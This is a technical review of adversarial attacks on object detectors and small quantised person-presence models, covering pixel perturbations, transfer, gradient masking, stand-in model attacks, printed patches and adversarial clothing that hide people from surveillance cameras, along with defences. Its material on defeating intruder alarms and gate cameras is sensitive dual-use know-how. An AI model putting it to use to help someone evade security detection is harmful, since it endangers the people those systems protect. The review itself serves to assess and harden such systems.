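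The table also shows a weakness of mAP as a measure. Vanishing and fabrication attacks both bring it close to zero, although they threaten opposite kinds of presence check. A burglar alarm fails if the detector misses an intruder, but it still sounds if the detector reports people who aren't there.

### Flooding the output

*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacks non-maximum suppression, which removes only boxes that overlap. Its perturbation raises the scores of as many candidate boxes as possible and shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so the detector treats each one as a separate object. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidates per image in this experiment, so the output is densely packed with tiny boxes.

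On COCO images, with a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% of the boxes that YOLOv3 reported were false under the weakest version of the attack, and 99.9% under the strongest. mAP fell from 45–59 to 0–17.8. Changing the overlap limit made little difference. Suppression that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them also failed to stop the attack.

These rates come from few images, 10 for most settings and 100 for two. Wang and colleagues also measured the distortion without capping it, and at the highest strength their search succeeded on only 4 of 10 images. The experiment proves that the step can fail completely, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that would happen.

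An attacker needs only one false detection to fool most presence checks. A single false "person" opens a gate that requires a face, while a gate that admits exactly one person would stay shut if the detector reported hundreds. Flooding the detector with false boxes is a greater danger to systems that count objects or have to respond quickly. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that adds false boxes only to slow the detector down. A model without suppression, such as YOLO26 with its single-box branch, has no suppression step to overload, though an attacker could still raise its scores.

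### A second team gets much smaller effects

Nguyen and colleagues also ran five published attacks under common conditions, on 5,000 COCO images. They allowed each attack ten queries to the detector and limited changes to 10/255 for attacks on the whole image. Their version of the TOG vanishing attack reduced the mAP of YOLOv3 from 52.8 to 32.1, a drop of 39%. Chow and colleagues had reported a drop from 54.9 to 0.5, or 99%, also on 5,000 COCO images, with the same number of queries and a tighter limit on the changes.

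The gap between the two effects is large. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may differ from the original ones for reasons such as their rewriting of the attack for different software and their use of differently trained weights. It isn't clear which change matters most. The larger effect is the relevant one for a worst-case assessment, because weaker results from a reimplementation don't invalidate the original attack's successes. The smaller effect perhaps better indicates what an attacker would achieve by reimplementing a published method without much tuning.

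### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

Whole-image attacks with full knowledge of the detector show no consistent advantage for two-stage detectors over one-stage ones. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an attack that aimed for any error left Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with an mAP of 2.6 and the one-stage detectors with 0.4 to 0.9. The vanishing attack left Faster R-CNN with 0.1, while the two SSD models, which are one-stage, kept 5.5 and 6.2. Two-stage detectors nevertheless have a reputation for being harder to attack. Earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues explains this partly by the fact that each feature in Faster R-CNN depends on a smaller part of the image.

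Transformer detectors use attention, a mechanism in which the network weighs information from every part of the image against every other part. The best-known one, DETR, outputs a short list of objects and needs no suppression. Nguyen and colleagues attacked it with EBAD, a method designed to fool unknown models by using known ones. Even when DETR itself was the known model, its mAP fell by only 8%, compared with 17% to 43% for five detectors without transformers.

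The 8% probably reflects how poorly EBAD suits DETR more than how robust DETR is. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack on the attention mechanism that stops the network from attending properly to the parts of the image that contain objects. Under the same limit on pixel changes, the strongest earlier attack left several objects detected, while the new one made the detections collapse. It worked on DETR and on DINO, a later transformer detector, and perturbations also transferred between the two.

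### When the attacker has a different model

An attacker without the target's weights has to make a perturbation for another network and rely on it transferring to the target. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between networks of the same design but poorly otherwise. A perturbation made for one Faster R-CNN reduced the mAP of another, which had the same backbone but was trained on more images, from 61.1 to 22.2. On a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, it reduced mAP only from 69.1 to 66.0.

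However, a shared backbone does not guarantee transfer. Chow and colleagues used detectors with the same backbone design, and perturbations made for the larger SSD cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 36.0. Perturbations made for Faster R-CNN barely affected the SSD, whose mAP fell from 79.8 to 78.1. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations transfer between models with the same type of backbone, even if the models perform different tasks, and less clearly between versions of one detector with different backbones. Together, these results suggest that a similar backbone still helps the attacker.

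Nguyen and colleagues generated perturbations on each of seven detectors and tested them on all seven, giving 49 combinations, using 500 images. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone was the most vulnerable when the attacker knew its weights, losing 43% of its mAP, but the least vulnerable to perturbations generated on the other six, losing 4.4% on average. In a separate test on 5,000 images, random noise of similar size reduced this detector's mAP by 2.4%, so a good part of the 4.4% loss may be unrelated to the attack's design.

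This helps manufacturers whose small detectors are unlike any public model, but many detectors probably resemble one. Wang and colleagues examined 1,696 object-detection projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven models, and that almost all the code could load pretrained weights. An attacker may therefore already have the weights of a device built this way, or very similar ones.

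An attacker can also prepare one perturbation on several models. When Nguyen and colleagues went from two known detectors to four, the drop in DETR's mAP grew from 17% to 25%, and the MobileNet detector's from 7% to 9%. The newest large detectors lost less. The larger version of Grounding DINO, which is trained on text as well as images, lost 6%. It lost 14% on objects that were small in the image and 3% on large ones. A person at the far end of a yard is therefore easier to hide than one at the door, and is also harder to detect even without an attack.

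Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, report much higher figures, with success rates of up to 100% when the attacker has full knowledge of the model and up to 98% otherwise. These are the best of many results on models that include YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. They limit distortion by the overall similarity of the original and altered images, rather than by a fixed ε for each input, and find that success rises as they accept more distortion. A 98% success rate in this study is compatible with a 4% loss of mAP in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

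### Predicting which people are easy to hide

All these figures are averages, and results differ widely between images. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, asked whether those differences could be predicted before running an attack. They used YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, on street scenes from the driving dataset BDD100K and on EventPed, a harder pedestrian dataset with night scenes and partly hidden people.

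Their estimate starts from the margin g between a person's confidence score s and the threshold τ:

g = log s − log τ

The person disappears when g reaches zero. Let b be the size of the gradient of g, which gives the rate at which the margin shrinks as the image moves in the most damaging direction. Let κ be the curvature in that direction, which describes how this rate changes along the way. After a move of length r, the margin is approximately

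g − b·r + ½κ·r²

The estimated difficulty is the smallest r at which this expression is zero. If the curvature is negligible, r is g/b. For an image with several people, Xu and colleagues take the lowest value, because they count an attack as successful once at least one person has disappeared.

They then ran two attacks on each image and recorded how many steps passed before the first success. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimate put the images in exactly the right order. For PGD, the correlation was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. For the TOG vanishing attack, it was 0.607 and 0.701.

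The figures for PGD are less surprising than they look because PGD follows the same gradient used for the estimate. TOG is the fairer test because it lowers the scores of all candidates and often has to suppress a second box that appears once the first is gone. On BDD100K, TOG's correlation with the estimate was 0.74 for images with one person and 0.50 for images with three. Still, many of the same images were hard for both attacks. Of the hardest fifth of images for one attack, 71% were also in the hardest fifth for the other on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

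Xu and colleagues used the estimate to spend more steps on hard images. This raised the success rate by up to 5.8 percentage points compared with assigning the same budgets at random, but on EventPed the gains were small, and in one comparison the success rate fell slightly. The estimate might be more useful to an operator than to an attacker. An operator who installs a camera and has access to the model could calculate the margin for people standing at different spots and see where it is smallest. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a fixed camera, and a large margin would not prove that a spot is safe.

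### What counts as a success

The margin also depends on the threshold, so the choice of threshold can determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a score of 0.90, b is 0.5 and the curvature is negligible. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the margin from 0.59 to 1.28 and the estimated distance from 1.2 to 2.6. Xu and colleagues allowed a total change of 2.0, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. On these numbers, the same attack would succeed at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.25.

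Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, though. Chow and colleagues counted detections over a range of thresholds and found that the vanishing attack sharply reduced them at every setting. A lower threshold would also make it easier to fool a gate that opens on a detection.

Definitions of success differ just as much. Suppose that 100 images each show three people, and that an attack hides one person in 60 images, all three in 20 and nobody in the other 20. Xu and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one person is hidden, which gives a rate of 80%. For vanishing attacks, Chow and colleagues count each person separately, which gives 40%. DPAttack, a patch method by Wu, Dai and Xia that Nguyen and colleagues review, counts as successful only if every box in the image disappears, which gives 20%. Only the last rate matters for a burglar alarm that sounds when it detects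 anybody.

Chow and colleagues' definitions of success are an imperfect fit for presence checks in other ways too. Their vanishing attack counts as a failure if any box still covers the object, whatever its label, so a person labelled as a dog counts as found. Their fabrication attack counts as a success if the total number of detections rises, even if the only addition is a chair. In their mislabelling test with the least likely class, fewer than 80% of objects received the target label, but nearly all lost the correct one. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who only wants to remove the label "person".

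Because of such differences, Nguyen and colleagues compared the attacks by relative drop in mAP instead of success rate. This makes the attacks comparable with each other, but no gate uses this measure.

### From an image file to a camera

Each successful attack proves that a harmful image exists within the stated limits for the model attacked. The true worst case is at least that bad and may be worse, since a stronger search could find more such images. These results are strong evidence that ordinary detectors are not reliable enough to make security decisions alone.

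Some of the same experiments cast doubt on whether an attacker could get those pixels into a working system, because many systems resize the camera image before the detector receives it. Chow and colleagues made perturbations for Faster R-CNN at 600 pixels, which reduced its mAP to 2.6 at that size. After resizing to 500 pixels the mAP was 15.1, and at 300 pixels it was 50.2, compared with 65.3 for unaltered images of that size. The attack by Xie and colleagues was less robust to resizing, with an mAP of 59.8 at 400 pixels. An attacker therefore has to know how the system processes images before detection, as well as the network itself.

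Computing time is another obstacle. Monitoring people who walk through an area requires two or three frames per second, according to an estimate cited by Nguyen and colleagues. On a desktop graphics card, a TOG vanishing attack took 0.4 to 1.7 seconds per image, depending on the detector, and Daedalus took more than 20 minutes. The perturbation that Chow and colleagues calculated in advance avoids this delay, because adding it to an image takes about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker would still have to insert it between the camera and the detector, and anyone with that access could more easily replay old footage.

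These perturbations change pixels throughout the picture, including the walls, the ground and the sky, by a few brightness steps. An intruder who can change only the scene therefore cannot use them without modification.

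## Measurements on small, low-precision models

Most of the detectors in the previous section are far too large for a microcontroller. The models that fit have fewer weights and usually store them in 8 bits instead of 32. Either difference could make them easier or harder to fool. Researchers have tested the effect of precision by attacking the same network before and after quantisation, but there is less evidence on the effect of size.

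### Rounding and useless gradients

Quantisation replaces each number in a network with the nearest of a limited set of values. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give the rule that one common method uses for a number x between 0 and 1 at a precision of n bits:

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

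Eight bits can represent 256 values, about 0.004 apart. Eight-bit weights take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit weights. The network can also run on chips that have no hardware for fractional numbers, which is one reason Pimpalkar and Niture quantised the person detector in their lift panel.

Quantisation can erase a very small perturbation and enlarge a slightly bigger one through rounding. For example, raising x from 0.400 to 0.401 has no effect, because both values round to 0.400. Raising it to 0.402 has twice the effect it should, because 0.402 rounds to 0.404.

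Quantisation also interferes with FGSM and PGD, which need the gradient. As one input to a quantised network rises gradually, the output changes in steps. The slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump, so the attacker cannot use the gradient to work out which way to change the input. This is a case of gradient masking. The network may be just as easy to fool, but the usual method of finding a perturbation no longer works.

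The steps come from rounding the activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. A network in which only the weights are rounded still responds smoothly to its input, because its constants change only slightly. This is consistent with experiments by Bernhard and colleagues, in which gradients vanished or became extremely large when the activations were rounded, but not when only the weights were.

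### Direct attacks on a person-presence model

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, ran ten attacks on small image classifiers at 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit precision. On Visual Wake Words, one of their three tasks, quantising the model from 32 to 8 bits lowered its accuracy on unaltered images only from 91.3% to 91.0%.

The researchers considered exact gradients impossible to calculate for the quantised models, because the software scales the numbers differently in each layer. Their direct attacks therefore used only the model's outputs. Three used the confidence scores, and two used only the final label. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack, in per cent. For the last column, they made the perturbations on the full-precision model and applied them to the 8-bit one.

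| Attack | Attacker sees | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, perturbation from full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, limit on each input | Scores | 37.6 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 67.7 |
| Square Attack, limit on total change | Scores | 45.3 | 42.8 | 64.6 | 51.7 |
| ZOO | Scores | 54.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 64.0 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| GeoDA | Label | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

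In the first row, quantisation appears to be a very effective defence. The attack cut the full-precision model's accuracy to 37.6%, well below the roughly 53% that a device could reach by always reporting "no person". The same attack lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

The last column suggests instead that the direct attacks on the 8-bit model failed to find perturbations that would have worked. All three score-based attacks did more damage to that model when Costa and Pinto prepared them on the full-precision version than when they prepared them on the 8-bit model itself. If the 8-bit model were as robust as the direct attacks suggest, perturbations designed for another model should not work better than ones designed for it.

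The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the score changes. In a low-precision model the score changes in steps, so a slight change to the input often has no effect on it. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, Costa and Pinto found that 70% of the values in the estimated gradient were zero at full precision and 88% at 8 bits.

The two label-only attacks had no effect on the person-presence model at any precision, although on CIFAR-10 they left the 8-bit model with 6.5% and 13.0% accuracy. Other methods defeated the full-precision person-presence model almost completely, so the label-only attacks probably failed because of how they search or the settings used, rather than because of any strength of the model. These results therefore don't show that hiding the scores makes a yes-or-no model safe.

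### Perturbations made on the full-precision version

An attacker who has the full-precision version of a model can calculate exact gradients on it and use the resulting altered inputs against the quantised device. Costa and Pinto's strongest test of this kind used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. It reduced accuracy to 1.3% on the full-precision person model and 2.2% on the 8-bit model. On average, the attack changed pixel values by only about one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

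DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, produced perturbations that carried over less well. They left the full-precision model with 7.5% accuracy but the 8-bit one with 69.9%. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantisation moves the boundary between the classes further from the average image. Another explanation is that DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so any slight shift of the boundary restores the correct answer. The AutoAttack result favours the second explanation, because if the boundary had moved much further away, changes of one brightness step should have failed.

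The gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit person models had a reported cosine similarity of 0.00, meaning that they pointed in unrelated directions. This is difficult to reconcile with the finding that the perturbation defeated the 8-bit model almost completely, because the linear argument shows that a perturbation in an unrelated direction has little more effect than noise.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 between full-precision and 8-bit versions of a small network. Their networks classify brain signals instead of images, but their method avoids the masking problem by simulating 8-bit arithmetic in a form that still gives usable gradients. Rounding to 8 bits did not make the network more robust to PGD, which cut accuracy from about 57% to 22.8% at full precision and 22.6% at 8 bits. Attacks on the real 8-bit hardware gave nearly the same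 results as the simulation, although that hardware ran parts of the network at full precision.

On the person-presence task, Costa and Pinto found that the 8-bit model was usually somewhat harder to fool than the unquantised one, though the difference was negligible against the strongest attacks. No attack they tested had a success rate more than a fraction of a percentage point higher against a quantised model than against the unquantised one. These results do not support the claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a 2026 paper on language models in small devices, that perturbations made at full precision often succeed more against quantised models than against unquantised ones. The paper is right, however, that masking creates a false sense of security.

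Patches are more relevant to an attacker who can change only the scene. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, made patches on full-precision classifiers and digitally inserted them into CIFAR-10 images, covering about 3.5% of each image. Across four networks and two kinds of patch, the success rate was 84% to 96% at full precision and 42% to 84% at 8 bits. The loss at 8 bits ranged from almost nothing to more than half of a patch's effect.

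Guesmi and colleagues summarise their results as success rates above 70% even at 2 bits, but their figures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are 50% to 66% at that precision. Low precision therefore weakens some patches considerably, but the remaining success rates would still be unacceptable for a gate, and the attacker had not adapted these patches to the quantised network.

### Attacks through a stand-in model

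Manufacturers may keep the full-precision model private, so an attacker might have only the finished device. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained a stand-in model using only the device's final labels, calculated perturbations on the stand-in and applied them to the device's model. The stand-in was not quantised, so masking did not affect it.

On the person-presence task, FGSM reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%, and PGD reduced it to 75.7%. No input changed by more than 8/255. The FGSM drop equals about one in seven of the images the model had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy much more, from 85.3% to 38.0%.

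A poor stand-in model seems more likely than the yes-or-no task itself to have made this attack harder. The stand-in agreed with the device on 82% of images but was only 72% accurate, compared with 84% for the stand-in on CIFAR-10. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no task is harder to attack because there is only one boundary to cross and no neighbouring class. That may contribute, but AutoAttack reduced another yes-or-no person model's accuracy to 2.2% with much smaller changes to the images.

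The attack took 50,000 queries. At the average time per query, that is 0.5 to 2.2 hours for the person-presence model on three commercial microcontroller boards. On the fastest board, the camera's limit of 30 frames per second determined the attack's speed. The Square Attack would have taken 9 to 88 hours on the same boards and would also have required the confidence scores.

The attack makes demanding assumptions about access, since the attacker needs temporary physical access to the device and has to feed it images in place of the camera's. Huckelberry and colleagues also gave the attacker images from the model's training set. An attacker who can replace the camera's images could simply feed the device a picture of an empty yard, as with any attack on the camera link.

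The results matter more if an attacker can study one device and then attack others of the same type. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may sell the same model in very large numbers, and that many small devices are hard or impossible to update. They mention stickers and printed clothing as ways to attack such devices, but tested only perturbations that cover the whole image.

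### Is the effect specific to quantised hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues claim that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. To test this, they applied the attack to full-precision versions of the same models. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and attack | 8-bit model | Full-precision model |
|---|---|---|
| Person presence, FGSM | 12.7 | 11.0 |
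| Person presence, PGD | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 |

These figures do not support the claim. On the person-presence task, the 8-bit model lost 1.7 points more accuracy under one attack and 1.7 points less under the other. The test used 1,000 images. An accuracy of around 75% on that many images has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily produce these gaps. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute the gaps to "attack nondeterminism". The CIFAR-10 differences both favor the 8-bit model but are small compared with the total loss in accuracy.

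They argue for a hardware-specific effect by comparing the stand-in method with other attacks. On the person-presence task, the stand-in method does better than two of the three score-based attacks at 8 bits but worse than all three at full precision, because the score-based attacks get much weaker at 8 bits while the stand-in method works about equally well on both. For example, the Square Attack with a limit on each input lowers the full-precision person model's performance by 53.7 points and the 8-bit model's by 5.0. The comparison is therefore further evidence of gradient masking, and the vulnerability seems to be much the same at either precision.

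Even the ranking at 8 bits is uncertain. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for the other attacks from Costa and Pinto, whose person model was apparently different, since its accuracy before any attack was 91.0% instead of 86.1%. That version of the Square Attack could also change each input by only about a third as much. The version with a limit on total change lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by 26.4 points, more than twice the loss from the stand-in method.

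### Hardening a small model

As discussed in the theory section, small networks may lack the capacity for adversarial training. Costa and Pinto tried adversarial training on the person-presence model. Under the same attack, the ordinary 8-bit model had 3.3% accuracy and the hardened model had 42.6%, although the perturbations against it were about twice as large in total.

The gain came with a large drop in accuracy on unaltered images, from 91.0% to 78.5%. That is below the benchmark's 80% target, which Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021) set in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* to leave room for losses from quantisation and rounding. Under attack, the hardened model still did worse than a device that always answers "no person". The model did not collapse as the smallest digit classifier did, but the result fits the view that small networks have little spare capacity. Confirming this would require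 training a larger network in the same way.

Filtering the image before it reaches the model seemed to work far better. A filter that reduces the number of colours and smooths the picture raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.2% to 95.3%. But Costa and Pinto had made the perturbations for a model without the filter, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an adaptive attack. The filter also appeared to raise accuracy on unaltered images from 91.0% to 96.6%, which is unexpected and another reason for caution.

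### Hidden scores, query limits and an authenticated camera link

Huckelberry and colleagues tested no defences, but the requirements of the various attacks suggest what a manufacturer could do.

The easiest defense is to hide the confidence scores. The Square Attack and ZOO, the only direct attacks that had any effect on the 8-bit person model in Costa and Pinto's tests, cannot work without these scores. According to Huckelberry and colleagues, many small devices already output only the label. Hiding the scores does not stop the stand-in method, but it leaves the attacker with less information.

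Limiting queries also slows the stand-in method. A device that gives 30 answers per second can answer 50,000 queries in under half an hour. At one answer per second this would take almost 14 hours, and at one every ten seconds almost six days. The model could still examine every frame, as long as the device releases its decisions at the slower rate and nothing else, such as its network traffic, reveals them sooner. An intruder alarm could hardly wait ten seconds, so the limit has to suit the check. The limit only delays an attacker, who could shorten the delay by dividing the queries among several identical devices, and fewer than 50,000 might be enough.

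Authenticating the camera link would block the route that Huckelberry and colleagues used. The camera adds a cryptographic code to each image, and the device rejects any image without a valid one. If the code also depends on a counter or the time, the device can reject replayed footage too. An attacker could still hold pictures in front of the lens, but this is slower, and the camera would not reproduce small pixel changes exactly.

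Keeping the full-precision weights private should help too. Attackers who had them reduced one person model to 2.2%, while those who had to build a substitute model reduced another only to 73.4%. The models and attacks differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much secrecy helps, but it suggests that manufacturers should avoid shipping a published model with its weights unchanged.

### Yes-or-no models and box detectors

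All the person-presence results come from classifiers that give one answer for the whole image. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) cites two box detectors for microcontrollers, TinyissimoYOLO and μYOLO, but neither Costa and Pinto nor Huckelberry and colleagues tested a box detector of this kind. Rounding should mask gradients in box detectors too, but its effect on attack success rates is harder to predict because a hiding attack has to lower several scores at once.

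The fall in accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4% also does not show how many of the extra errors were missed people and how many were false reports. If half of 1,000 images showed a person and all 127 extra errors were misses, the attack would hide about a quarter of the people. If all were false reports, a burglar alarm would be no less likely to detect an intruder.

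## Laboratory tests with printed patterns

An attacker who can change only the scene needs a pattern that still works after a printer has reproduced its colours and a camera has filmed it from an arbitrary distance and angle. In 2017, nobody had shown that any pattern could fool an object detector under these conditions. Researchers debated the question using stop signs, which are flat, easy to print and important to self-driving cars, but the same difficulties apply to a patch held up to a gate camera.

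### Early tests, in which most signs stayed visible

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) calculated perturbations against YOLO for 100 photographed stop signs. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the percentage of prints on which YOLO found a stop sign.

| Print | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
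|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| FGSM, one step | 57 | 29 |
| FGSM, repeated in small steps | 29 | 27 |
| L-BFGS, a search for a small perturbation | 34 | 33 |

The two stronger methods roughly halved detection at half a metre but made no difference at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching such a sign would still recognise it in most video frames, because the fine detail of the perturbation is lost when the sign is small in the image.

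The test was too weak for such a broad conclusion. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints, so few signs were left to hide, and each perturbation had been calculated for a single view. Coarser FGSM patterns, calculated on a traffic-sign classifier, also provided some evidence against that conclusion. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 7% of the signs with these patterns, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones. That part of the test used 30 signs, so the difference is between two signs and nine, but it suggests that the other patterns failed because their detail was too fine rather than because of distance itself.

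Another team had put posters and stickers on stop signs and fooled a sign classifier from many positions. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that team's videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifier had received small images cropped closely around the sign, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern appears at a different size and position each time.

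They also had a theoretical reason for doubt. A pattern that works from every distance and angle must produce errors across a continuous family of images, and they saw no obvious reason why a network's errors would be so regular. They did suggest that training on many views of each object might lead a network to treat those views alike, and so to repeat its errors across them. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

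In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised patterns to fool the object detector Faster R-CNN, using frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. Three of these patterns reliably fooled the detector when added digitally to new footage, but two of them worked only occasionally once printed. The third was much more extreme, and the detector missed the printed version in a video filmed from a passing car, though the researchers noted that the sign contrasted poorly with a tree behind it.

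### Optimising over many simulated views

The more convincing replies of 2018 relied on a wide range of simulated views, an idea called expectation over transformation. A program draws the pattern into many scenes at random sizes, angles and positions, and adjusts it until it does well on average:

minimise over δ: E[ s(t(δ)) ]

Here δ is the pattern, t(δ) is a randomly chosen view of it, and s is the object's highest score across all candidate boxes in that view.

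Suppose a specialised pattern lowers a sign's score from 0.90 to 0.10 at one distance but leaves it at 0.90 at four others. A general pattern lowers it to 0.40 at all five. The average score is 0.74 for the specialised pattern and 0.40 for the general one, so the program selects the general one. With a threshold of 0.5, the general pattern hides the sign at every distance, while the specialised pattern hides it at only one.

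This method produces a patch that anyone can see. Fine detail that helps in one view tends to disappear or have no effect in another, so the changes that remain are usually large and coarse.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) printed altered stop signs that the detector Faster R-CNN misclassified as other objects. They photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Faster R-CNN labelled the strongest "person" sign as a person in 13 of the 15 photographs, but a less conspicuous version in only 2. At 60 degrees, it detected all the strong designs as stop signs. The simulated views used to design the signs had left out the distortion that occurs at such angles.

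The "person" sign matters most for presence checks because it is in effect an appearing attack. Its success depends on the score threshold. Chen and colleagues counted every detection with a score of at least 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, "person" would have been the top label in only 9 of the 15 photographs.

They also drove slowly towards the signs in a car park, with a real stop sign next to each altered one. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. Of the 405 frames showing the "person" sign, it reported a stop sign in one, a person in 190 and nothing in the other 214. It never recognised two other altered signs, which they filmed for 445 and 367 frames. The real sign makes this test convincing because it rules out poor light, motion blur and distance as causes of the failures. Chen and colleagues had criticised the sign by Lu, Sibai and Fabry on this point, saying that even people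 would have found it hard to see against its background.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, whose signs had failed to fool detectors in 2017, tried again in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They put either a full-size poster or two stickers on a stop sign, then filmed it while moving closer, from nine metres away until it left the frame. They had designed the patterns to fool YOLOv2, but also ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

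| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

The patterns succeeded less often outdoors in every case, and the drop was largest for Faster R-CNN, the detector they were not made for. Even the remaining transfer to that detector is probably an overestimate, because it ran with a threshold of 0.8, which makes misses more likely, and Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an unaltered sign.

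In a preliminary test of an appearing attack, researchers put several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLOv2 reported stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera was never more than three metres away, and the results were sensitive to its movement and the surroundings.

Chen and colleagues found that transfer varied a great deal between models when they tested the "person" sign on seven other detectors, using the same 15 photographs. Three detectors recognised it as a stop sign in no more than 4 photographs, and the other four did so in 11 to 15. One of the three was an SSD with a MobileNet, the kind of network found in many small devices, which recognised the sign in only 2 photographs. It recognised a different altered sign in all 15 photographs, so distance and angle do not explain its misses.

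By the end of 2018, printed patterns had fooled detectors in front of real cameras, but it was unclear whether attackers would bother to use them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that altering a stop sign takes far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over it or knocking it over. The equivalent at an entrance would be to hide behind a large piece of cardboard. A test on people therefore has to show that the pattern works better than an ordinary obstruction of the same size.

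### A patch that hides people

People vary more in appearance than stop signs do, because they differ in clothes, build and posture. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. They tried to lower YOLOv2's object score, its class score or the product of the two. As a control, they used a patch of random noise in the same place.

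They inserted the patches digitally into pedestrian photographs from a public collection called INRIA and set the threshold at 0.4.

| Patch | People still detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Made to lower the class score | 77.58 |
| Made to lower the product of both scores | 39.31 |
| Made to lower the object score | 26.46 |

The figure is 100% because Thys and colleagues took YOLOv2's own detections as the correct answer, which leaves out people the detector misses anyway. Covering part of the body with noise hid about 13% of the people it had detected, and the best patch hid about 74%. The pattern itself therefore accounts for roughly 61 percentage points, so the patch does not work mainly by covering the body, at least against this detector.

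Patches that lowered the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, designed to lower both the class score and the objectness score, ended up looking like a teddy bear to both people and the detector. Such a patch may work less well on a model that was not trained to recognize teddy bears.

All these figures come from digital images. For the printed patch, Thys and colleagues show only example footage, in which it "seems to work quite well" if the person holds it in the right place. The footage shows that a printed patch can hide a person from YOLOv2 in some frames, but they did not measure how often.

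### Clothing covered all over

A flat patch faces in only one direction, so it stops working when the wearer turns away. Thys and colleagues suggested printing a patch on a T-shirt, and another group made such a shirt in 2020. In 2022, Hu and colleagues published AdvTexture, a pattern that repeats over the whole garment so that part of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) retested this clothing together with their own pattern, designed for cameras that look down from a height. Their program simulates a moving person in patterned clothes and penalises a pattern especially heavily if the detector finds the person again after a long run of missed frames. They then filmed people in real garments with a surveillance camera mounted three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors. The table shows how often, in per cent, the detector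 found the wearer with a threshold of 0.5.

| Movement | Ordinary clothes | AdvTexture (2022) | AdvSerial (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Sneaking | 100 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| Turning round | 100 | 21.7 | 17.6 |
| Running | 100 | 48.9 | 15.8 |
| Walking | 100 | 53.3 | 35.6 |
| Swinging the arms | 100 | 61.3 | 29.3 |

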